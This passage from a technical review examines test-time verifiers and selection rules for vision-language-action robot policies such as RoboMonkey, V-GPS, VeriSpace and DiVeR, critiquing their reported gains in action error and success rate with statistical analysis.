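A selector can also reduce action error by choosing a typical action. If the demonstrator's action and the policy's samples are independent draws from the same bell curve with spread s, a randomly chosen sample has a root-mean-square distance of √2 × s from the demonstrator's action, while the centre of the curve has a distance of s. A selector that always chose the centre would reduce the error by 29% compared with random choice, even without access to the scene. Kwok and colleagues partly address this by including majority voting in the comparison, and their verifier had a lower error than voting at every number of candidates. The average of the 64 samples would be a stronger baseline, because the mean minimizes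 squared error.

With other policies the reductions were smaller:

| Policy | Error of a single action | Error with the verifier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 0.196 | 0.166 | 15.3% |
| CogACT | 0.145 | 0.133 | 8% |
| SpatialVLA | 0.137 | 0.130 | 5.3% |

The verifier helped least where the policy was already most accurate. The verifier may be too coarse to improve on a good policy, or a good policy's candidates may differ too little for selection to matter. SpatialVLA also sampled at a lower temperature than OpenVLA did on the real robot, which makes candidates more alike. Action error alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

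Kwok and colleagues also trained a verifier to predict each candidate's error as a number instead of learning from pairs. The two versions performed about equally well on familiar scenes. On 1,000 states from held-out recordings with new instructions and environments, the version trained on pairs chose actions with 6% lower error from 64 candidates. Ranking carried over to new scenes better than estimating exact distances, which makes sense because a selector only needs the order. But both versions are judges, so the result doesn't compare judging with generating.

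### Whether lower action error means more success

RoboMonkey lowered action error and also raised success rates, by 25 percentage points on unfamiliar real-world tasks and 8 on familiar simulated ones, according to the published version. V-GPS also lowered OpenVLA's action error offline, but it reduced OpenVLA's success rate on the same simulated tasks.

Comparisons between policies give more reason for doubt. *AutoEval* (2025) tested six policies, including OpenVLA and Octo, on a WidowX arm, with 50 trials per policy on each of five tasks. All six had Bridge V2 in their training data. Policies with lower action error on recorded data tended to perform worse on the real robot. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) had earlier found that simulated trials predicted the real ranking of policies much better than action error did.

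*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) traces one cause in detail. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm putting a ball in a basket, then compared their errors on 25 held-out recordings with the results of 930 real trials. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower errors tended to succeed less often. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, and in 96% of its trials the arm never left its resting position.

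Comparing actions with a recording can't reveal that a robot arm would never start moving, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. Staying still can even score well, since it exactly matches the recording in the idle moments before the demonstrator starts. When Cowling cut these moments from the training data, success rose from 5% to 49%, although the error on recordings looked slightly worse. A verifier trained to prefer whichever action is closer to the recorded one could learn from such moments to favour staying still.

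His results also give some support for action error as a predictor of success. For SmolVLA, one of the four policies, lower error strongly predicted success among the trials in which the arm started moving. But this correlation covers models trained on different numbers of demonstrations, and more demonstrations improve both error and success. Across all trials, action error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. The study covers one task on one arm, and it measured most of the policies' errors over different lengths of time, which may explain part of the reversed ranking.

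*How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) reports that a team in a 2026 robot competition still found action error useful for noticing when further training had begun to overfit. It also warns that action error doesn't capture mistakes that build up over time, the physics of contact, or a policy's ability to recover from mistakes.

These studies compare whole policies, while a verifier compares candidate actions from one policy in one state. That narrower comparison removes some of the mismatch, such as the effect of measuring errors over different lengths of time, but other problems remain.

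### Small errors and alternative grasps

Action error combines the errors in all of an action's numbers into one, although the same error may be harmless in one number and make the robot fail in another. Montagut Bofi, García Blasco and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Group Error, Not Total MSE*, saw this on a wheeled robot with 11 joints. Further training of part of a policy lowered its total error by 9%, but successful lifts fell from 20 of 20 trials to 15 of 20. The gripper's error had halved while the arm's had doubled. In the five failures, the robot closed the gripper around the object but couldn't lift it cleanly.

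The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. A deviation of three centimetres may have no effect while the arm crosses empty space, but one centimetre during the grasp can make the plastic pepper fall. The harmless deviation would still have the larger action error. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) proposes a measure that filters out errors irrelevant to the task, and reports that it tracks success better than the ordinary measure in simulation and on real robots. The paper acknowledges that its measure can still be misleading when a policy solves the task in a valid way that the demonstrations don't include.

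That last problem affects the verifier's training as well as its evaluation. Suppose the robot can grasp an object from the left, at position −1, or from the right, at +1, but misses at 0, in the middle. Demonstrators choose each side half the time. When the middle is compared with the right-hand grasp, the action closer to the demonstrator's wins. If the demonstrator went right, the right-hand grasp wins. If the demonstrator went left, the middle wins, because it is at a distance of 1 and the right-hand grasp is at a distance of 2. Over many demonstrations each wins about half the time, so the verifier learns to score a miss as highly as a good grasp.

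A policy trained on the same recordings can avoid this mistake by sampling left and right equally often. Gaussian perturbation could then bring the mistake back, because a Gaussian fitted to samples from both sides is centred between them. It is unclear how often real states look like this, but when they do, the policy has learned something about good actions that the verifier's labels obscure.

### The same demonstrations used twice

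When a verifier lowers the error below that of the greedy action, it is using information that the policy's greedy output doesn't reflect. Both models learn about good actions from demonstrators, but the experiment doesn't show that judging is easier to learn than generating from the same data. RoboMonkey's verifier had extra training focused on Bridge V2, while OpenVLA learned from a much broader collection of robots and tasks. The verifier also adds a second model of 7 billion parameters, and two models with different errors can do better together than either does alone.

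The training objectives differ too. OpenVLA learns to assign high probability to the recorded action, which doesn't directly reward a near miss over a distant one. The verifier learns from distances, which are what the test measures. Training the policy further on the same recordings, with a distance-based loss and the same amount of computation, might achieve some or all of the 21% reduction without a verifier. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later compared putting more resources into verification with putting them into the policy. The offline test in the RoboMonkey paper has no such comparison, so we can't attribute its 21% reduction to judging actions being easier than generating them.

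## Success rates with and without a verifier

Action error doesn't show whether a robot completes its task, so most papers on verifiers also report success rates. Researchers run a frozen policy on a set of tasks, run it again with a verifier choosing among its samples, and compare the two success rates. *DiVeR* (2026) still uses this set-up.

The comparison measures S, the success rate with the verifier, but not O, the oracle's rate, because the robot executes only one candidate per decision. Yuan and colleagues point out that separating the possible gain from the actual gain requires outcomes for several candidates from the same state.

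The policy's own success rate can stand in for U, the rate under uniform selection, only if the policy draws each candidate independently and in the same way that it draws an action when running alone. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) relies on this condition. When it holds, executing one of two candidates at random gives the same distribution of actions as drawing only one. It fails if the policy alone takes its most probable action while the candidates come from random sampling, or if the system alters the candidates before the verifier scores them.

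### A value function for five policies

V-GPS, the system of Nakamoto and colleagues, is an early case with VLAs and other general-purpose robot policies. In its training data, the last three steps of each demonstration get a reward of 0 and all earlier steps get −1. With the discount factor γ = 0.98, an action taken n steps before the last three has a return of

−(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ),

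which is about −9 for n = 10 and −32 for n = 50. The value function therefore learns a discounted countdown to the end of the task, and a candidate scores well if it should bring the end closer.

The training method, Cal-QL, trains each value to match the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. It adds a penalty so that the value function doesn't overrate actions unlike the demonstrators'. The penalty lowers the scores of actions that a learned policy proposes and raises those of the demonstrators' actions. It stops lowering a score once it falls below the value of a reference policy, which keeps the scores on a realistic scale. Because the penalty favours the demonstrators' actions, V-GPS may learn some of the same preference as RoboMonkey's verifier, although V-GPS's labels come from task completion.

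The value function has 25.6 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest policy it was paired with and less than half a percent of OpenVLA's 7 billion. It was trained on Bridge V2 and Fractal, a set of 130,000 recordings of a Google robot. The training data for all five policies also included both datasets.

On a real WidowX arm, Nakamoto and colleagues sampled 50 candidate actions per decision from Octo-small-1.5 and executed the one with the highest value. They ran 20 trials per task.

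| Task | Successes without V-GPS | Successes with V-GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper in pot | 3 | 7 |
| Sweet potato on cloth | 6 | 7 |
| Mushroom on cloth | 7 | 14 |
| Mushroom in pot | 6 | 11 |
| Sushi in pot | 2 | 6 |
| Spoon in pot | 5 | 8 |
| All six | 29 of 120 (24%) | 53 of 120 (44%) |

For two success rates p₁ and p₂ from n trials each, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

p₂ − p₁ ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n].

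Over all 120 trials, this gives a gain of between 8 and 32 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. For the pepper alone, the range is −6 to 46 points, so the rise from 15% to 35% could be chance.

Some of the improvement came from better timing of the gripper. Octo tended to drop the mushroom before it was over the cloth, and the value function gave higher scores to candidates that kept the gripper closed until it was. With the sushi, Octo held on too long, and the value function gave higher scores to candidates that let go at the right moment. These may be among the easier judgements for a verifier, since the gripper is either open or closed and the camera often shows whether the object is above its target. They require less prediction than judging whether a grasp on a slippery pepper will hold.

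The average gains in simulation were mostly small. Nakamoto and colleagues used SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks modelled on real robot set-ups, with four tasks for the WidowX arm and two for the Google robot.

| Policy | Average success without V-GPS | With V-GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Octo-small | 27% | 34% |
| Octo-base | 17% | 18% |
| Octo-small-1.5 | 2% | 18% |
| RT-1-X | 12% | 14% |
| OpenVLA | 24% | 27% |

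The gains varied widely between tasks. On the four WidowX tasks, Octo-small's average success rate rose from about 31% to 38%, and the whole gain came from putting an eggplant in a basket, where success rose from 49% to 84%. The average for the other three tasks fell slightly, from 25% to 23%. Nakamoto and colleagues expected the greatest benefit on the eggplant task because it requires precision: a wall stands between the sink and the basket, and an imprecise movement hits it. Stacking blocks also requires precision, but success on that task stayed at 7%. Either Octo-small seldom proposed a good stacking movement or the value function didn't identify one, and we can't tell which from the success rates.

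The eggplant task is also the only one for which they report the result of choosing uniformly at random among Octo-small's samples. This succeeded 49% of the time, the same as Octo-small alone, so the value function accounts for the gain on this task. When the same value function scored random actions instead of Octo's, the robot never succeeded. This value function therefore needed Octo's samples, although a perfect verifier could have succeeded with enough random ones.

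The method used to train the value function made a large difference. Nakamoto and colleagues trained a second value function on the same recordings and labels, using IQL instead of Cal-QL. On the eggplant task, Octo-small succeeded 84% of the time with the Cal-QL version and 59% with the IQL version. OpenVLA succeeded 14% of the time alone, 20% with Cal-QL and 54% with IQL. Which version worked better depended on the policy, so it is hard to say how well a verifier judges actions without naming the policy that proposes them.

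### RoboMonkey in simulation and on a real arm

Kwok and colleagues tested OpenVLA with and without their verifier on four WidowX tasks in SIMPLER. With the verifier, a system they call RoboMonkey, it succeeded in 47.5% of trials, about 9 percentage points more than OpenVLA alone (the published version of the paper gives 8). The gain was 19 points on the eggplant task, where OpenVLA often collided with the wall, and 10 points on stacking blocks, so the average gain on the other two tasks was small.

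RoboMonkey's resampling and gripper vote could raise success even if the system chose randomly among the resulting candidates, and the paper compares random choice with the verifier only on action error. However, Kwok and colleagues also trained verifiers on increasing numbers of action comparisons, and average success in SIMPLER rose from 37.5% to 46.3%. With the verifier trained on the fewest comparisons, the system did about as well as OpenVLA alone, which suggests that voting and resampling contributed little and that most of the gain depended on what the verifier had learned. But a badly trained verifier can do worse than random choice, so it may have hidden a benefit from voting.

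On a real WidowX arm, Kwok and colleagues chose tasks that differed from the training data, with new objects, instructions or distractors. They ran ten trials on each of four tasks for each system. RoboMonkey succeeded in 24 of 40 trials (60%), OpenVLA in 14 (35%) and V-GPS in 12 (30%). The interval for RoboMonkey's advantage over OpenVLA is

25 ± 1.96 × √[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65)/40] × 100 ≈ 25 ± 21 points,

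or roughly 4 to 46 points. The verifier probably helped, but the data fit a trivial benefit nearly as well as a huge one. The interval also covers only luck in the trials, and four other tasks might have given a different average.

OpenVLA never succeeded at putting a banana into a yellow basket, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to its failure to tell the two yellow objects apart. A verifier can still help a policy that fails every trial, because some of the policy's candidate actions at each decision can still move the arm in the right direction. If the verifier favours those candidates slightly each time, it can bring the arm to the banana after many decisions.

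Kwok and colleagues conclude from the real-robot trials that their verifier is much less sensitive to unfamiliar conditions than OpenVLA, but the trials don't measure the verifier's sensitivity. A verifier could lose much of its accuracy in a new scene and still raise the success rate, as long as it stays somewhat better than random choice.

They also trained both models further on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks with several stages each. OpenVLA succeeded in 49.8% of trials alone and 56.5% with the verifier. If the 500 trials they report were the total for each system, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 0.5 to 13 points. That total would mean 50 trials per task, but some of RoboMonkey's per-task figures, such as 59%, can't come from 50 trials, so the count may have been higher. Five of the ten tasks account for nearly all the improvement, led by a 23-point gain on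 putting soup and sauce in a basket. Both tasks that involve putting a moka pot on the stove showed no change.

### Why V-GPS helps OpenVLA in one paper and hurts it in another

Nakamoto and colleagues report that V-GPS improved OpenVLA in SIMPLER, but Kwok and colleagues report that OpenVLA did worse with V-GPS than alone, both in SIMPLER and on the real arm. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

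The two groups tested different versions of OpenVLA. Nakamoto and colleagues used an early release, which succeeded in 5% of trials on the four WidowX tasks. Kwok and colleagues used a later one, which succeeded in nearly 40% on the same tasks. V-GPS could therefore lower the later version's success rate by much more than the early version's. It may also have had less room to improve the later version. The early version reached 54% on the eggplant task only with the IQL value function, whereas *VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 54% on that task for OpenVLA with no verifier.

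On the real arm, Kwok and colleagues also ran V-GPS in a weaker form. Its creators drew 50 samples and took the best, while Kwok and colleagues drew 10 and set the temperature to 1.0. That temperature is apparently β in the softer rule, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). Suppose the scores follow the countdown and about 50 steps remain. A candidate that would finish one step sooner than the other nine then scores about 0.37 higher, and the rule picks it 14% of the time, compared with 10% under uniform selection. The rule still rarely picks candidates that would cost many steps, but it makes little use of small differences in score. The weaker form can't explain the simulated result, because there Kwok and colleagues tried the same settings as V-GPS's creators and reported the best one for each task.

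The measured gain may also depend on how OpenVLA chooses actions without a verifier. If it takes its most probable action when alone, V-GPS has to choose among random samples that may be worse on average than that action. The verifier must make up this loss before it can show any gain. RoboMonkey's bell curve and vote pull its candidates towards the middle of the samples, which may spare it part of the loss. Neither paper reports OpenVLA's success when one of its samples is picked at random, with each equally likely, which would have shown whether this loss occurs.

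The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. Nakamoto and colleagues ran 50 trials per task with OpenVLA, so the rise from 24% to 27% is a rise from 72 to 82 successes in 300 trials. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 10 percentage points. On the real arm, V-GPS had two fewer successes than OpenVLA in 40 trials. Zhao and colleagues found 72 successes in 200 simulated trials with V-GPS and 74 without it. All three comparisons are consistent with V-GPS having little or no average effect on OpenVLA.

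RoboMonkey shows a similar pattern when another group runs it. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it raised OpenVLA's success rate from 37% to 40.5%, but lowered success on putting a carrot on a plate from 22% to 12%. The tests used 200 trials per system, too few to rule out that the 3.5-point gain is consistent with the 8 or 9 points reported in the RoboMonkey paper. Researchers know their own method best and have more reason to tune it carefully, so the results in a method's own paper are probably closer to its best performance than to its typical performance.

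### A verifier with depth images

The VeriSpace verifier receives the camera image, the instruction, and a depth map, which gives the distance to each point in the scene. Like RoboMonkey's verifier, it is a 7-billion-parameter model based on LLaVA that learns to prefer whichever action is closer to the demonstrator's. Zhao and colleagues also train it to write out its reasoning before scoring an action. It names the relevant objects, describes their relative positions, and assesses whether the action would bring them closer to the goal.

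Every system was tested in the SIMPLER simulator with 8 candidate actions and 50 trials on each of the four WidowX tasks. VeriSpace raised OpenVLA's success rate from 37% to 55%, a gain of 18 points with a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 28. Success at stacking cubes rose most, from 28% to 62%. With π0-FAST, a stronger policy, success rose only from 57% to 60.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a real Franka arm, however, VeriSpace raised π0-FAST's average success rate from about 57% to 72% over six tasks with 50 trials each.

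Most of the gain with OpenVLA depended on depth information, which OpenVLA itself didn't have. Without it, VeriSpace reached 42%, a gain of 5 points instead of 18. If a verifier has more information than the policy, it can choose better actions even if judging is no easier than generating. Zhao and colleagues argue that the gain comes from the parts of the model designed to use depth, not simply from the added input. But those parts need the depth input to work, so removing it doesn't show which explanation is right.

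SpatialVLA, a policy that estimates depth from its camera images, succeeded in 42.7% of trials alone and 53% with VeriSpace. The verifier therefore helped a policy that already had depth information, which is some evidence that the gains don't come only from giving the verifier information the policy lacks. However, the estimated depth may be less accurate than what the verifier received, and SpatialVLA also differs from OpenVLA in its training and architecture.

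Zhao and colleagues don't explicitly report a success rate for choosing among the samples at random. Their table of running times lists OpenVLA with "repeated sampling" at 37% success, the same as OpenVLA alone, but they don't state how the robot chose among the samples. If it chose at random, this result is the missing control, and it would suggest that sampling at their temperature didn't lower OpenVLA's success rate.

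### When the judge also gives advice

*E-TTS* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines selection with feedback to the policy. Most of the policies it uses produce intermediate reasoning before an action. E-CoT, for example, writes a plan and lists the positions of the objects it sees. The system samples a piece of reasoning and then several actions based on it. A vision-language model with no special training scores the reasoning, a second model trained on pairs of actions scores the action, and the system ranks the candidates by the product of the two scores. If the best candidate scores below a threshold, the first model writes a short criticism, such as advice to align the gripper with the spoon before grasping. The policy receives this advice with its instruction and generates a new batch.

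On three WidowX tasks in SIMPLER, the full system raised E-CoT's success rate from 7% to 40%. RoboMonkey raised it to 26%, and plain best-of-N selection with the untrained model as judge raised it to 24%. On a real Franka arm, the full system raised the success rate of another policy, MolmoAct, from 22% to 49% over four tasks with 40 trials each.

Removing the written advice reduced E-CoT's success in SIMPLER from 40% to 25%, about the level of plain best-of-N selection. The advice changes what the policy generates, so the gain it adds doesn't come from choosing among a fixed set of candidates. The full system's results may be better evidence that feedback helps a policy than that judging actions is easier than generating them.

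Ye and colleagues report a rare negative result from a plain best-of-N test with MolmoAct. On LIBERO's goal tasks, success fell from 87.6% to 70% when a general vision-language model, not trained as a verifier, chose among five samples. Such a model may be poor at judging robot actions, or MolmoAct's random samples may be worse than the action it takes on its own. Picking at random from the same samples would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that test for any policy.

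The comparison with RoboMonkey is uneven as well. For each decision, Ye and colleagues' system can draw up to 20 batches of 20 actions. They let RoboMonkey draw two actions from E-CoT and then ten from a bell curve fitted to those two, although its creators started from at least five. A curve fitted to two points is very rough, and a majority vote between two gripper settings can end in a tie. Despite the difference in candidates, both systems took about 13 seconds per step.

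The paper also contradicts itself about the action verifier's training. Its main text describes data collected in SIMPLER and LIBERO, the simulators used for testing, but an appendix states that the training excluded all test environments. If the main text is right, then unlike E-CoT, the verifier was trained on data from the test simulators.

### Other differences between the two conditions

In all four papers, adding a verifier changed other things at the same time.

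| System | Parameters added | Other advantages over the policy alone | Choice of settings in simulation | Success with uniform selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-GPS | 26 million | Labels for task completion | Best of six for each policy | One task |
| RoboMonkey | 7 billion | Resampling and a gripper vote | Best of six for each task | Not reported |
| VeriSpace | 7 billion | Depth maps and spatial reasoning labels from other models | 8 candidates throughout | Unclear |
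| E-TTS | About 14 billion | Written advice, memory of earlier steps | Several settings varied on a test task | Not reported |

RoboMonkey's verifier starts from LLaVA, a vision-language model pretrained on a vast number of images and texts. OpenVLA starts from a different vision-language model, so the verifier might be better at distinguishing a banana from a yellow basket simply because LLaVA learned the difference better. A fair control would train LLaVA on the same data to generate actions, then combine its output with OpenVLA's. If that helped as much as the verifier, the benefit would come from having a second model and not from its role as a judge. VeriSpace without depth added the same 7 billion parameters as the full version but gained far less, so size alone isn't enough.

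V-GPS is the least affected by this concern because its value function is small and learned from recordings also used to train the policies. Its real-robot gain with Octo is therefore the best evidence among these results that a verifier can learn something useful that a policy of similar size hasn't learned from the same recordings. But Octo learned to imitate every step of a demonstration, whereas the value function learned which steps are closer to the end. The gain could come from this difference in objectives, and Octo might have learned the same information if its objective had used it.

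Extra computing time is easier to justify when objects stay still. V-GPS took 0.12 seconds per decision to choose among 50 samples, instead of 0.075, which still fits within the 0.2 seconds between the WidowX arm's actions. RoboMonkey takes 0.65 seconds, several times as long as OpenVLA takes for one action. Testing whether judging is a good use of that time would require comparing it with other uses of the same time, such as running a larger policy or averaging many samples.

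Choosing settings after seeing the results inflates the measured gain. Kwok and colleagues tried six combinations of sample numbers for RoboMonkey in SIMPLER and reported the best for each task. They did the same with six settings for V-GPS. Suppose all six settings have a true success rate of 40% and each gets 100 independent trials. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the highest of the six averages 1.27 standard errors above the true rate, so the best setting appears about 6 points better than it is. Kwok and colleagues don't give the number of trials, and shared starting positions would reduce the effect, but a bias of this size would be a large part of RoboMonkey's 9-point gain. V-GPS had the same advantage and still fell below OpenVLA, which makes its failure in those tests more credible.

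Nakamoto and colleagues selected the best setting for each policy, which biases the results less where they ran more trials. For the smaller policies, with 300 trials per task, the bias in the six-task average is only about one point. For OpenVLA, with 50 trials per task, it is about 2 points, against a reported gain of 3. Ye and colleagues varied settings on what appears to be the spoon task, which they also used for their main comparison. Changing one threshold moved success between 33% and 71%, a wider range than the difference between their system and RoboMonkey on that task. Kwok and colleagues used one fixed setting per system in their real-robot comparisons, so those are less exposed to this problem, but with ten trials per task, one lucky grasp changes a task's success rate by 10 points.

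## Different selection rules on the same candidates

Adding a verifier to a robot usually changes several things at once, such as the number of samples and the information the system receives. Researchers can isolate the effect of the selection rule by applying different rules to candidates that the same frozen policy generates in the same way. Any difference in success beyond chance then comes from the rule.

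This design can also show how much task information a selector needs. A policy occasionally samples an odd movement, such as a lurch away from the object, and a rule that avoids such movements could raise the success rate without estimating whether any action will work. A selector is *outcome-blind* if it uses no information about which actions led to success. If an outcome-blind selector achieves most of a verifier's gain, that gain is weak evidence that the verifier judges actions well.

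Two selection rules choose from the same candidates only at the first decision. Once they choose different actions, the robot ends up in different states, where the policy proposes different candidates. Success over a whole episode therefore also depends on how well each rule keeps the robot in states the policy can handle.

### Choosing the most typical candidate

One outcome-blind rule picks the candidate that lies closest to many of the others. Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues (2025), in *KDPE*, apply it to Diffusion Policy, a diffusion model that generates short trajectories. At each decision they sample 100 trajectories and take the eighth action of each, the last one that the robot executes before it samples again. The density around an action is proportional to the sum, over all 100 sampled actions, of

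exp(−½[d²/σ₁² + θ²/σ₂² + g²/σ₃²]),

where d is the distance between the two gripper positions, θ is the angle between their orientations and g is the difference in gripper opening. The three σ values set how quickly similarity falls off. The robot executes the trajectory with the highest density, and the method needs no training. Because it always returns an actual sample, it avoids the miss that averaging a left-hand and a right-hand grasp can produce.

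Rosasco and colleagues tested two versions of Diffusion Policy on seven simulated tasks, using two training sets for three of the tasks. Their baseline picked one of the same 100 samples uniformly at random, and they also tried picking the least typical sample.

| Choice among the same 100 samples | Convolutional policy | Transformer policy |
|---|---|---|
| Least dense | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| Uniform | 84.9% | 79.3% |
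| Densest | 88.2% | 81.2% |

The 95% interval for the gain from picking the most typical sample instead of a random one is about 1 to 6 points for the convolutional policy and −1 to 5 for the transformer. Picking the least typical sample lowers the success rate by much more than picking the most typical one raises it. On a tool-hanging task, picking the least typical sample left the convolutional policy with a success rate of 7%. Unusual samples are therefore worse on average, but a random draw seldom picks the least typical of 100, which limits how much a robot can gain by avoiding them.

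A density rule also amplifies whatever the policy does most often. The densest candidate is almost certainly good if 70% of the candidates in a state cluster around a good grasp, but almost certainly bad if only 30% do and the rest cluster around a bad grasp. Majority voting in language models has the same weakness.

### The policy's own confidence

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, score candidates by the policy's confidence, using a method called MG-Select. It works with policies that write an action as a series of tokens, much as a language model writes text. For each token, the policy computes a probability distribution P from its full input. It then computes a second distribution, Q, with the instruction, the robot's joint and gripper readings, or both masked. The difference between them is

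KL(Q‖P) = sum over all tokens v of Q(v) log[Q(v)/P(v)],

which is zero when the distributions are equal. A candidate's score is usually the sum of this quantity over its first five tokens. A high score means that the missing input would have changed the policy's predictions a lot, so the candidate probably reflects the instruction or the robot's position more than habit. The rule is blind to outcomes but not to the task.

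On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, MG-Select raised the success of a policy called π0-FAST from 40.2% to 48.1%. But Jang and colleagues had also retrained the policy with parts of its input masked at random, and this alone brought it to 42.7%. Their comparison of selection rules on the retrained policy is more informative:

| Rule | Candidates | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 1 | 42.7% |
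| One random sample | 1 | 43.8% |
| Highest confidence relative to a uniform distribution | 4 | 46.5% |
| Most probable candidate | 4 | 46.8% |
| MG-Select | 4 | 48.1% |

MG-Select gains 4.3 points over a random sample, and taking the most probable of the four candidates gains 3.0. With 3,600 trials per rule, a difference between two of these rates has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so the 1.3-point difference doesn't show that masking the input works better than using the policy's ordinary probabilities.

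On four WidowX tasks in SIMPLER, the original policy succeeded 46.9% of the time and the retrained policy with MG-Select 50.3%. RoboMonkey's 7-billion-parameter verifier reached 50.7% when choosing among four candidates from a retrained policy. A variant of MG-Select that scores only the first token reached 52.1%, but by the paper's definition it can't choose among the candidates. The policy computes both distributions for the first token before sampling anything, so all four candidates get the same score. If the code follows the definition, an arbitrary pick did as well as both real selectors, and the gain came from retraining or sampling. The RoboCasa results fit this reading, because the one-token variant succeeded there 44.1% of the time, nearly the same as a single random sample.

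In the SIMPLER test, both selectors chose among nearly identical candidates because the sampling temperature was 0.1. With 288 trials per system, the margin of error is about 8 points.

MG-Select with retraining also raised success on the LIBERO simulated tasks, from 92.0% to 93.1% for π0-FAST and from 69.1% to 71.7% for OpenVLA. On a real Franka arm, the retrained policy with MG-Select succeeded in 47.9% of 96 trials, compared with 37.5% for the original policy. In the only real-robot test without retraining, which used two tasks with unfamiliar objects, success rose from 53% to 72%, but with 32 trials per condition, the confidence interval for the gain runs from −4 to 42 points. Jang and colleagues tried up to 210 combinations of four settings and reported the best result for each policy, which inflates the gains.

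### Closeness to familiar data

TACO, another outcome-blind method, selects actions that resemble those in a dataset. *DiVeR* describes TACO and compares it with other selectors. A network with fixed random weights turns each state-action pair into a list of arbitrary numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the pairs in the dataset. The second network's error is low on pairs like the ones it trained on and high elsewhere, so the error is a rough inverse count of how often similar pairs occurred. TACO picks the candidate with the lowest error.

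In these tests, TACO changed success by between −0.5 and +2.2 points relative to a single sample. The training data may explain part of this poor result. TACO was trained on the policy's own attempts at the tasks, drawn equally from successes and failures, so half of what it learned to treat as familiar came from failed attempts. A version trained only on successful attempts might choose better, but its training would then use information about outcomes.

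### Learning from the policy's own successes and failures

*DiVeR* proposes a verifier that learns from the same kind of attempts but uses their outcomes. A frozen policy tries each task many times, and every step gets the label of its episode, success or failure, so nobody has to label individual actions. A small classifier then learns to predict whether a state and action came from a successful episode.

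Let p be how often a particular state and action occur in successful episodes, and q how often they occur in failed ones, with both kinds of episode weighted equally. If the classifier outputs f, its average loss there is

−p log f − q log(1 − f),

which is lowest at f = p/(p + q). The score log[f/(1 − f)] then equals log(p/q), the logarithm of the ratio of successful to failed visits. For example, a pair that is three times as common in successful episodes gets f = 0.75 and a score of about 1.1.

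Within one state, this ratio ranks candidate actions in the same order as the fraction of visits that ended in success. An ideal classifier therefore ranks actions by the policy's chance of succeeding if it takes the action and then continues as usual. This is the value function that the policy improvement argument requires. A real classifier only approximates it, because the labels are crude. If the robot grasps the pepper perfectly but drops it later, every step of the grasp is labeled a failure.

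In most steps of an episode, such as when the arm crosses empty space, the policy's candidates are nearly the same, so there is little to learn about choosing between them. DiVeR therefore gives more weight to training states where the candidates disagree. For each state, it samples 32 candidates from the policy and measures the variance of their internal representations. A state whose variance is z standard deviations above the average for its episode gets a weight of exp(0.5z), kept between 0.4 and 2.5. The weight is 1.65 at one standard deviation above average and 0.61 at one below.

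Candidates can disagree even when the choice between them doesn't matter, as when two ways around an obstacle are equally good. An appendix to the paper tests the disagreement measure on 500 simulated states by executing the candidates and estimating how much the best one improves on a random one. This improvement has a rank correlation of 0.49 with disagreement, so disagreement is a useful but loose guide to where the choice matters.

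### How much the outcome labels add

The paper compares the selectors on 18 RoboCasa tasks and on LIBERO-Long, the long tasks of LIBERO. The policies are π0 and π0.5, two VLAs that turn random noise into action chunks. SVM is an earlier verifier that also learns from successes and failures, but weights all states equally and takes camera images and raw actions as input. The table gives success rates in percent for LIBERO-Long with 16 and then 32 candidates, and for RoboCasa with 16.

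| Selector | Learns from outcomes | LIBERO-Long, π0 | LIBERO-Long, π0.5 | RoboCasa, π0 | RoboCasa, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | – | 83.5 | 93.5 | 32.2 | 43.1 |
| Uniform | No | Not reported | Not reported | 33.0 | 44.1 |
| KDPE | No | 82.8, 82.3 | 94.5, 95.7 | 35.0 | 43.3 |
| MG-Select | No | 83.3, 86.3 | 96.5, 96.8 | 28.6 | 51.3 |
| TACO | No | 83.5, 85.0 | 95.5, 95.7 | 32.7 | 43.9 |
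| SVM | Yes | 85.5, 86.5 | 94.0, 97.0 | 33.9 | 46.9 |
| DiVeR | Yes | 87.5, 89.3 | 97.0, 97.5 | 38.1 | 54.7 |

DiVeR has the highest success rate in every column, but an outcome-blind rule sometimes comes close. With π0.5 on RoboCasa, DiVeR gains 10.6 points over uniform selection, and MG-Select gains 7.2, about two thirds as much. With π0.5 on LIBERO-Long and 32 candidates, MG-Select gains 3.3 points over a single sample and DiVeR gains 4.0. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long and four candidates, MG-Select raises success from 52.5% to 54.5%, SVM to 55.0% and DiVeR to 55.5%.

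The outcome-blind rules are less dependable. None of the three improves on the baseline in every column, whereas both outcome-trained verifiers do. With π0 on RoboCasa, MG-Select falls 4.4 points below uniform selection, while DiVeR gains 5.1. KDPE gains 2.0 points there but lowers π0's success on LIBERO-Long. Someone choosing an outcome-blind rule in advance could easily choose one that lowers the robot's success rate.

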